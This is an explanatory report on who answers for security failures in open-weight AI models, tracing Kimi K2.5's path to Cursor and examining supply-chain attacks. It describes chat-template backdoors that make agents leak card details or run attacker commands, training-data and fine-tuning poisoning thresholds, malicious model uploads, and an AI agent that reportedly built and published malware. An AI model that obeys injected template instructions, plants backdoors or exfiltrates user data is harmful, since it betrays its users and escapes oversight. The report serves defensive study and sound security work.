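# Who is accountable for security failures in open-weight AI models

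## How open-weight models reach the organisations that use them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Examples include large language models such as DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and OpenAI's gpt-oss. "Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and found that the share going to models with disclosed and available training data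 fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, keep verified accounts on its site. This is a loose measure of adoption, since a company can hold an account without running a model in a product.

Several parties usually handle an open-weight model before a business runs it, and any of them can introduce a security flaw. The publisher trains the model and first releases its weights. A maintainer converts, compresses, retrains or republishes a model that someone else made. A hub, such as Hugging Face, hosts and distributes the files, and an adopter uses the model in its own work or in a product. One organisation can hold two of these roles at once, as happened with Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026.

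### From Moonshot to Cursor's customers

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on approximately 15 trillion tokens (short fragments of input) of text and images, starting from one of its earlier models. The token figure comes from the page for Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF*, a converted copy of the model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. While Moonshot held the only copy, it could see the training data, choose the tests and decide whether to publish. Once it had published the model, it could not undo that decision, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied.

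Developers can release open-weight models through hubs such as Hugging Face, which host the files for download. A hub can see what people upload and from which account. The founder of Drupal, a web-publishing project, argues in the essay *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a hub also decides what to tell visitors about a model's origin, which security checks to run, and which access restrictions to enforce. A hub can take down a repository, the folder that holds a release, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

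Few organisations own the hardware to run a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 2 bits per parameter, the same model would take up about 260 gigabytes. Unsloth, which publishes such conversions, offers Kimi K2.5 in several sizes and recommends at least 240 gigabytes of memory for the small ones. It also warns users that the conversion has no vision support, although the original accepts images. An organisation that adopts a conversion may therefore be running a model that differs from the one the original publisher tested, even if whoever converted it is competent and honest.

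The chip maker NVIDIA released its own quantised version of Kimi K2.5 on 2 February 2026. NVIDIA's model page, *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026), describes the model as "not owned or developed by NVIDIA" and refers readers to the documentation for the original. That description is accurate about the training, but NVIDIA produced the quantised weights that people download from its account.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its model Composer 2 by training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further. It chose Kimi K2.5 partly for how efficiently it runs and partly on evaluations of how well it predicts Cursor's own code, knows coding, and keeps track of a program's state. None of these evaluations measures security. Cursor first trained the model on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to reward its better attempts at coding tasks. Composer 2 can edit files, run commands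 on a computer and search the web. Cursor's software, not the weights, grants these permissions, which limit how much damage a bad output can do.

Cursor accesses Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a firm that runs models on its own machines for other companies, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot says the arrangement is part of an authorised commercial partnership. Such a contract presumably gives Moonshot some leverage over Cursor that it lacks over an anonymous downloader.

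Cursor's customers had the least information about the model they were using. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports that Cursor did not disclose at launch that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that this became known only after Moonshot employees looked into Composer 2 themselves. A Cursor employee then said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. Until then, a customer who read about a flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to think it concerned Composer. The successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, and deeplearning.ai's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the model's additional training data as undisclosed.

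The powers of the parties divide roughly as follows.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher (Moonshot) | Training data, training process, its own test results | The weights before release, and any later version | The release itself, but not the use of existing copies |
| Maintainer (Unsloth, NVIDIA) | The released package and its own alterations | Any part of the package it republishes | Distribution of its own version |
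| Hub (Hugging Face) | Uploaded files and the accounts behind them | Scans, access rules, what visitors learn about origin | Further downloads from its site |
| Adopter (Cursor, also a maintainer) | The package, its own tests and logs | Its own copy, plus permissions, data access and human approval | Its own use, and the product built on it |
| Customer of the product | Outputs, and whatever the adopter discloses | The settings that the adopter offers | Only its own use |

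### What is in a model package

An adopter that runs a model itself downloads several things together. The weights take up nearly all the download space. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each a number, since the model computes only with numbers. The settings record facts the software needs to assemble the model, such as how many layers it has. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into a single piece of text for the model and marks where each speaker's turn begins.

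Some packages include additional code. A setting called "trust_remote_code" lets the loading software run code from the repository on the adopter's computer. On the Hugging Face discussion page for Kimi K2.5, a contributor offered a converted tokenizer and said it doesn't need this setting. A package may also include an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to make one.

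The weights and settings are data, but the template and any extra code are programs. Someone who alters the template can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, so an adopter that examines only the weights misses part of what it will run.

A model card, the documentation page released with a model, should explain where the model came from, but cards seem to get worse the further a model is from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each fine-tuned model to its parent. It found large family trees in which the cards become shorter and rely more on boilerplate and automatically generated text.

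### Who makes the files that adopters run

GGUF is a format that stores most of the package in a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the file's three sections: a header that identifies the format and counts the contents, a metadata block with the settings, tokenizer and chat template, and then the quantised weights. As of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the quantised models on the site.

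The 1.8 million files average ten per repository, and there are 3,130 distinct templates, or one for about every 57 repositories. Nobody can read that many files by hand, but a determined team could read the templates, which are short programs. The team would still have to find out which templates the publishers wrote and which ones somebody changed later.

Publishers typically release only full-precision weights. Fogel and colleagues explain that the ecosystem then relies on community members to produce the quantised files that people actually run. Many of these are volunteers, who ordinarily have no contract with the adopter and may have no contact with the publisher. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together drew over 22% of recent downloads. Lmstudio-community alone drew 16.4%, compared with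 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, even after the study's filtering of automated traffic, but newer figures also suggest that community accounts play a large role. A later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, ranks Unsloth, "a community account", as the third-largest source of derivative models, after Qwen and Google.

### The difference from a hosted model

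The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only through a service it controls, so it can monitor requests and change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot change copies that others have downloaded.

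When a model is centrally controlled, customers must wait for its maker to notice a fault and act on it. An organisation that runs gpt-oss-120b itself can test the weights, keep a version it trusts and retrain it, but nobody else will repair its copy. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 but serves it as a hosted product, so Cursor can withdraw or replace Composer for all its customers, even though Moonshot cannot withdraw Kimi K2.5.

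### Accidents, backdoors and tampering

Poisoning means corrupting training data or weights so that a model learns behaviour its users do not want. Suppose a garden centre uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions, and someone who helped collect the training data added invented conversations to it. In each one, the user's question mentions marmalade and the answer ends with a remark about penguins. The trained model answers questions about compost normally, but when a customer asks whether marmalade attracts wasps, it gives a sensible answer and then adds a remark about penguins.

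Planting the invented conversations was poisoning. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the word "marmalade" is its trigger. Staff could ask thousands of ordinary questions and never see a penguin. If the conversations had put penguins into every answer, that would still be poisoning but not a backdoor, and staff would notice straight away.

Security failures, of which backdoors are only one kind, differ in what an investigator could hope to find. When a weakness is unintended, there is no one who planned it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data), and add that standard evaluations often fail to flag the loss. If someone deliberately planted a backdoor during training, the publisher's own release contains it, whether or not the publisher knows, so there is no clean original for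 comparison.

In tampering after release, someone alters a copy of a sound package, in the weights or in the files around them, and passes it on. The alteration may be a backdoor, but a clean original exists, and comparing the copy with it can expose the change. Quantisation makes the comparison harder because it rewrites the weights, so even a legitimate conversion will not match the publisher's files.

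### Four meanings of "responsible"

Accountability means having to answer for a failure. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate for the harm. The everyday word "responsible" covers both and more, so people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about who was responsible.

If the garden centre had downloaded a tampered conversion and the model gave away customers' home addresses, whoever altered the file would have caused the failure. The hub might have been able to prevent it with a better scan, and so might the garden centre, by keeping the addresses out of the model's reach. A regulator may have required the publisher to document the model, or the garden centre to protect personal data, and these duties can apply before anyone is harmed. A court might also order the garden centre to compensate its customers. Who caused the failure and who could have prevented it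 are questions of fact, but regulatory duties and compensation depend on local law, and a party can owe either without having caused the failure. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models more often go through many stages of modification, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

In June 2025, Fogel and colleagues reported to Hugging Face and LM Studio that an altered chat template could make a model act against its user's interests. Hugging Face concluded that this was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, whose software runs downloaded models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. If "responsible" means having caused the harm, both companies have a point, since neither would have written the malicious template. Their position is weaker if it means being able to prevent the harm,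 because Hugging Face chooses what its scanners look for, and an LM Studio user may be one person with a single large file and no original to compare it with.

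## Checking the files around the weights

LM Studio advises adopters to review a model before trusting it. They can begin with the files around the weights, since checking these takes no knowledge of neural networks. A download can do harm even if its weights are the ones the publisher released, and some harmful downloads contain no weights. A file may be in a format that runs code when software opens it, someone may have altered the chat template, or an account name may lead the adopter to the wrong package.

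Hugging Face also scans what people upload. Fogel and colleagues list four kinds of scan: a comparison with known malware, a check for unsafe file formats, an analysis of model files by the security firm Protect AI, and an analysis of binary files by another firm, JFrog.

### File formats that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so opening a stranger's pickle file amounts to running their program. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the weights and a header that describes them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) adds that the safetensors loader rejects any file with space left over after the declared weights, so an attacker cannot append a hidden program.

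An adopter can therefore avoid the pickle problem by accepting only safetensors files. Adopters who accept pickle files depend on scanners, which attackers have evaded. In 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found models on the hub that opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker remote control of the machine, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The Next Web (2026) reports that the attackers compressed the files in an unusual format, which broke PickleScan, Hugging Face's tool for inspecting pickle files. Hugging Face has since brought in JFrog and another security firm, Wiz, to improve its scanning.

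*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a malicious pickle file that an investigator identified on 30 March 2026, after it had been on the site for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner had either reported "No issue" or not yet scanned it. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, while the smallest of Alibaba's main Qwen2 models takes up about a gigabyte at 16 bits per parameter, so a glance at the file list would have raised suspicion.

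Attackers don't need pickle if the adopter turns on "trust_remote_code", which lets a package run its own Python code. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered. Starting in September 2026, seven accounts hosted 31 repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, which together drew over 32,000 downloads. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

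The Protect AI and JFrog scanners checked for known malware and dangerous formats but missed what the Python code would do. That is hard to judge automatically because legitimate installation scripts also download files and start other programs. Nobody knows how many servers the campaign infected. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later.

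On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a fake Llama model whose bundled code stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built and published the model, and that the code first ran on the agent's own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published another model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

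Several of these fakes contained no real model. A hub could check for that with little effort and without judging whether any code is malicious, but an attacker could respond by including a small genuine model.

Leaving "trust_remote_code" off protects an adopter only if the loading software respects the setting. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. An adopter who followed the usual advice could still have been exposed, and only Hugging Face could fix the flaws for everyone.

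### Altered chat templates

The chat template runs every time someone sends the model a message. Fogel and colleagues altered templates to behave exactly like the originals until the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. The altered template then places extra instructions, which the user never sees, at the top of the text the model receives, ahead of any instructions from the adopter. The attacker needs no access to the model's training or to the adopter's computers.

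The study tested 18 models from seven families on 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the trigger. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of questions correctly on average. Accuracy barely changed with only the trigger or only the altered template, but fell to 14.8% with both. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

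Individual models varied widely around these averages. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from answering 97.2% of questions correctly to 0.2%, while Qwen3 with 4 billion still answered 67.6% correctly. Fogel and colleagues observe that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be easier to exploit this way, though they do not establish causation. They also ran three of the 18 models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, and found little difference between the engines. This makes sense because each engine runs the template before the model runs.

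An altered template can do more damage when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools. Fogel and colleagues ran agents on set tasks from two public test suites, for 3,868 attempts in total. On AgentDojo, the larger suite, the altered template made gpt-oss-20b carry out the attacker's goal in 69% of triggered attempts, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

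The test suites come with defences against malicious instructions in emails, web pages and tool descriptions, but the template inserts its instructions before the model reads any of these. Most of the defences made little difference. One cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B on the other suite, Agent Security Bench, from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

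In a smaller demonstration, a web-browsing agent shopped at a mock store with test card details. In all four triggered attempts, it sent the details to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase as usual. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a customer could receive the right goods and have no reason to suspect anything.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the scans flagged none of them. A template is plain text made up of ordinary template commands, so it contains nothing the four kinds of scan look for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *BadTemplate* that the hub's checks missed their altered templates. When they asked a language model to judge the templates, it caught only a small fraction.

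The template that Wang and colleagues made adds its hidden instruction to every conversation and leaves the model to detect the trigger. An adopter could expose this by printing the full text that the model receives for any ordinary question. This test would not expose the templates that Fogel and colleagues made, because those add nothing until the trigger appears.

#### The attacks of November 2026

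Both studies used the researchers' own files, but attackers have since used the method. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected may be lower.

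ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) attributes 482 of the downloads to three models from an account called timdedid. When the user's message contained a common phrase, their templates gave any coding agent with command-line access an instruction to download and run a script. The other 1,946 downloads were of two models from an account called Mir2k, which combined the template with a weakness in the GGUF format. Software that opens a GGUF file reads only the parts listed in the header, so it ignores anything after the weights, where Mir2k had placed a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control.

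In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November, when nothing in the files started the hidden program. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the templates so that the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. Anyone who inspected the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another download source.

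Five repositories out of more than three million is a very small share, but the scan searched for altered GGUF files, so it does not give a full count of malicious models. It would miss the fake Qwen2 packages, for example, because they relied on Python scripts.

#### A bug that software makers could patch

CVE-2024-34359, an earlier and different kind of chat template flaw, was in the software library llama-cpp-python. The library ran templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could run any code on the adopter's computer. Its developers released a fix in May 2024, and adopters who installed the update were safe from that attack.

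The templates in Fogel and colleagues' study only add text, as every chat template must, and the harm comes from the model following that text. Because the templates run no forbidden code, a fully updated system is still exposed. A software maker can fairly be blamed for a bug like CVE-2024-34359, but it could not block the newer attack without breaking templates that work properly. Those who write, host or choose the template are better placed to prevent the attack.

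### Comparing the template with the original

The easiest remedy is to compare the downloaded template with the publisher's. If the garden centre downloads a volunteer's GGUF conversion of a Qwen model, its technician can copy the official template from Alibaba's repository, extract the template from the GGUF file and compare the two line by line. Fogel and colleagues released a program that does this for a pair of GGUF files. It first compares a short fingerprint computed from each template and, if the fingerprints differ, displays the changed lines.

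In their study, the malicious addition was fewer than ten lines long, in templates that can run to hundreds, so a person reading the whole template could easily miss it. A comparison shows only what has changed, so the technician has much less to read, and the alteration stands out even if the attacker partly disguised it. An adopter can also automate the comparison, so that no model goes into use until it passes.

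If the two templates match, the technician knows that nobody has altered that part of the package. If they differ, somebody still has to find out why, because there is often a good reason. Organisations add their own standing instructions, adjust how the template marks each speaker, or build in safety rules. Fogel and colleagues wrote safety templates that, combined with a safety-minded system prompt, raised the rate at which models refused malicious requests by 12.5% on average. A comparison would flag those templates just as it would flag a backdoor.

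Fogel and colleagues conclude that false alarms make the approach impractical at scale. This objection is stronger for a hub, which would have to investigate every harmless change in thousands of templates, than for a single adopter. The garden centre has only one model to check, and reading a few changed lines is worth the small effort before giving that model access to customers' data. If its staff cannot follow the changes, they can replace the template with the publisher's, as long as the conversion still works with it.

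Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs scan for templates that go through the conversation, test the user's words for a particular phrase and then insert instructions. Each step is common in legitimate templates, but the combination is unusual, especially when the inserted text contains a claim of authority or a web address. Such a scan would have caught the altered models in their evaluation. An attacker who knew about it could disguise the phrase or spread the steps across the template without breaking the backdoor. Scanning would therefore stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for others. Comparing a template with the original is harder to evade but produces more false alarms.

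A template comparison also covers only the template, so it would have missed the program that Mir2k hid after the weights. A separate check can find such additions by calculating from the header where the file should end. The comparison also requires an original that the adopter can trust, and because GGUF files circulate without signatures, the adopter has to find that original by name.

### Lookalike and re-registered names

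An adopter usually finds a model by its name, which on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model title. In May 2026 an attacker exploited this by copying the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word and publishing it under the account name "Open-OSS". The card included instructions to run a script, which fetched a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The program was not in the repository, so a scan of the repository's files could not have found it.

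*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security firm HiddenLayer, reports that the fake reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The firm considers the numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

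Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a package is safe. Following the link to the hub from the publisher's own website is a better check. Hugging Face was better placed than any single visitor to notice the imitation, because it has information that adopters lack, such as when an account was created and where its likes came from. It also put the fake at the top of its own list.

A model name that was once correct can later become unsafe. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old account name and upload a different model under the same title. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the replacement. If the organisation had moved the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so users may not notice the change. The redirection stops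 once somebody else registers the old name and recreates the model there, and users then receive the new file.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On each, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and gained access to the environment that ran it. On Vertex AI, this was an isolated container with limited reach. Both were demonstrations and did not target customers. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable account names written into thousands of open-source projects, which Google's check does not protect.

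A scan of the files would not reveal that an account name has a new owner. An adopter can check whether the account still exists and whether the hub redirects the request, but someone could register the name the day after the check. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that experts advise requesting one specific version of a model, identified by its commit (a recorded state of the repository), and storing it somewhere the adopter trusts. The stored copy then stays the same even if the account changes. Anyone who had saved the earlier version would also have avoided Mir2k's later template, but their copy would still have contained the hidden program.

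## How weights are poisoned and how little it takes

A model package can pass every check on its other files and still contain a backdoor in the weights. An attacker can put it there by corrupting the training data, training the finished model further, or editing the weights directly. The method determines what access the attacker needs and who might notice.

### How a model learns a hidden behaviour

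The training software repeatedly shows the model an example, compares the model's output with the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the desired output more likely. Suppose the garden centre's training data contains 10,000 ordinary conversations and 100 in which a question about marmalade gets an answer that ends with penguins. Training moves the weights towards producing penguins only after "marmalade", because never producing them would fit the 100 badly and always producing them would fit the 10,000 badly.

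A technician can read the trigger in an altered chat template because it is written as text. In a model trained on poisoned data, the trigger exists only as small differences among billions of weights, many of which the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two rates. The attack success rate is how often the hidden behaviour appears when the trigger is present, and the false-trigger rate is how often it appears without the trigger. An attacker also wants the model to do its normal work as well as before, so that nobody has a reason to investigate.

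### Text from the public web

Publishers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, where anyone can post. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which few attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 created a working backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models trained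 on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment.

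Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%, or about half a million documents. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the risk from a single request is lower.

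With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and it would be wrong to quote it as the number needed for every backdoor.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances of doing this through public comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages from an existing web crawl, replaced the comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters behind an open training dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comments. About 72% of the planted comments survived when the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those got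 through the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would therefore have to target nearly 200,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues think is feasible with automated posting tools.

This calculation combines two experiments that used different kinds of text. The documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens and included long stretches of gibberish, while Graf and colleagues planted readable questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. Graf and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer has a language model rewrite the text before training. This removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's. A slanted opinion may therefore be more likely to reach a model than the backdoor that needs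 only 250 documents.

The publisher is best placed to notice poisoned web text because it holds the data and chooses the filters, but it would have to find about 420,000 tokens among 260 billion. Site owners can delete suspicious comments on their own pages, but they cannot see a campaign spread across thousands of other sites. Most downloads are of models whose training data is not available, so adopters usually cannot inspect it.

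### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than the initial training, and someone has usually selected them. For an agent, each example records how a person or another model completed a task, such as finding a customer's order and changing the address. Developers can buy these records, download shared collections, or record a capable model performing tasks.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, measured how many poisoned records it takes to corrupt an agent. In a simulated customer-service job, they added poisoned records to 4,000 clean ones so that a trigger would make the agent send a customer's details to an outside server. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned records, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. On a web-browsing test with about 45,000 records, the attack first succeeded with 225 poisoned records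 and worked 99.1% of the time with 454. The poisoned agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as clean ones, so monitoring their performance would not have exposed the backdoor.

The team also poisoned a smaller agent without touching its training data directly. They hid instructions in a tool and in web pages that a stronger agent used while collecting that data. When the stronger agent obeyed them, its mistake became a training example for the smaller one. After this training, the smaller agent followed the same hidden instructions in 100% of customer-service tasks, up from 17%, and in about 92% of web tasks, up from 41%.

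Whoever assembles the fine-tuning data has the best chance of noticing this kind of poisoning. That may be the publisher, a maintainer, or an adopter that trains the model further, as Cursor did. They can read individual records and trace them to a supplier or website, which nobody can do from the finished weights. Automated screening is a poor substitute for this inspection. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety models over the directly poisoned records, and none caught more than 7.8%. The model that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service records, because they contained addresses and card numbers.

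### A base model that is already poisoned

An attacker can download a reputable model, train a backdoor into it, and publish the result as an improved version. Because they control the whole training run, they do not have to get anything past a filter.

In July 2026 the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten training examples to give an open-weight model a backdoor that let an attacker run code remotely, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, which draws on reporting by The Register. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, puts the cost at $100, and ThreatCluster puts it at less than that. Her demonstration doesn't establish that ten examples are usually enough. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service test, 40 had no effect.

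A backdoor that works in many settings seems to take more. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft and Northeastern University (*Kerkoporta*, 2026) planted backdoors in two Qwen3.5 models that serve as coding agents, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. The trigger could appear in any file the agent read while working. It made the agent delete the user's files, leak the commands the user typed, or open a connection for the attacker.

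With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in training but never in five public code repositories that were new to the model. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, it worked in those repositories in 84% to 95% of attempts. The backdoor almost never activated without its trigger. An outside supplier would struggle to add that much poisoned data unnoticed, but a maintainer running its own training can use as much as it likes.

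The training records came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but an attacker cannot choose which tool a victim will use. Syros and colleagues therefore tested the poisoned models in other tools too. In Claude Code, the attack's success rate was 97% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger one. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source tool, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex.

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at coding, but further training on ordinary coding tasks repaired some of the damage. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on a test of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean original, so an adopter who chose by that test would have preferred the poisoned model. The larger model recovered less, scoring 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 54.3% for the original, mainly because it ran out of time more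 often. An adopter who tested both versions might have noticed the slowdown, but it would not have pointed to a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

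A maintainer that has unknowingly used poisoned data is best placed to find out, because it has the training records and the model from before and after training. If the maintainer is the attacker, nobody else has those records, so the adopter is best placed to notice a problem. The adopter can compare the model with its stated parent and see what the agent does on the adopter's computers.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

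Adopters often train a downloaded model on their own data, but early evidence suggested that this might not remove anything hidden in it. According to Hu and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors deliberately fine-tuned into models survived safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Later experiments on agents had mostly similar results. Boisvert and colleagues trained heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, but the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service test and every time in the web test. The clean data for the web test came from the same collection they had originally poisoned, which should have given the training a good chance of overriding the backdoor. In *Kerkoporta*, the training that repaired the models' coding ability left the attack success rate almost unchanged.

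Some backdoors weaken with further training. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this behaviour slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that later fine-tuning weakened it more in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that the backdoor lasted better in larger models. After all the clean training, their natural trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest.

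The two studies planted different behaviours, a mild preference in one and an exact command in the other, and their later training also differed. Neither tested a model close to the size of Kimi K2.5, so it is unclear which trend would hold for it. An adopter therefore cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. If Kimi K2.5 had contained one, Cursor's extensive further training would have been weak evidence that Composer 2 was free of it.

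### Adapters and direct edits

An adapter can carry a backdoor without the maintainer republishing the base model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different designs. The models inserted malicious code when they worked on particular software projects and otherwise behaved normally.

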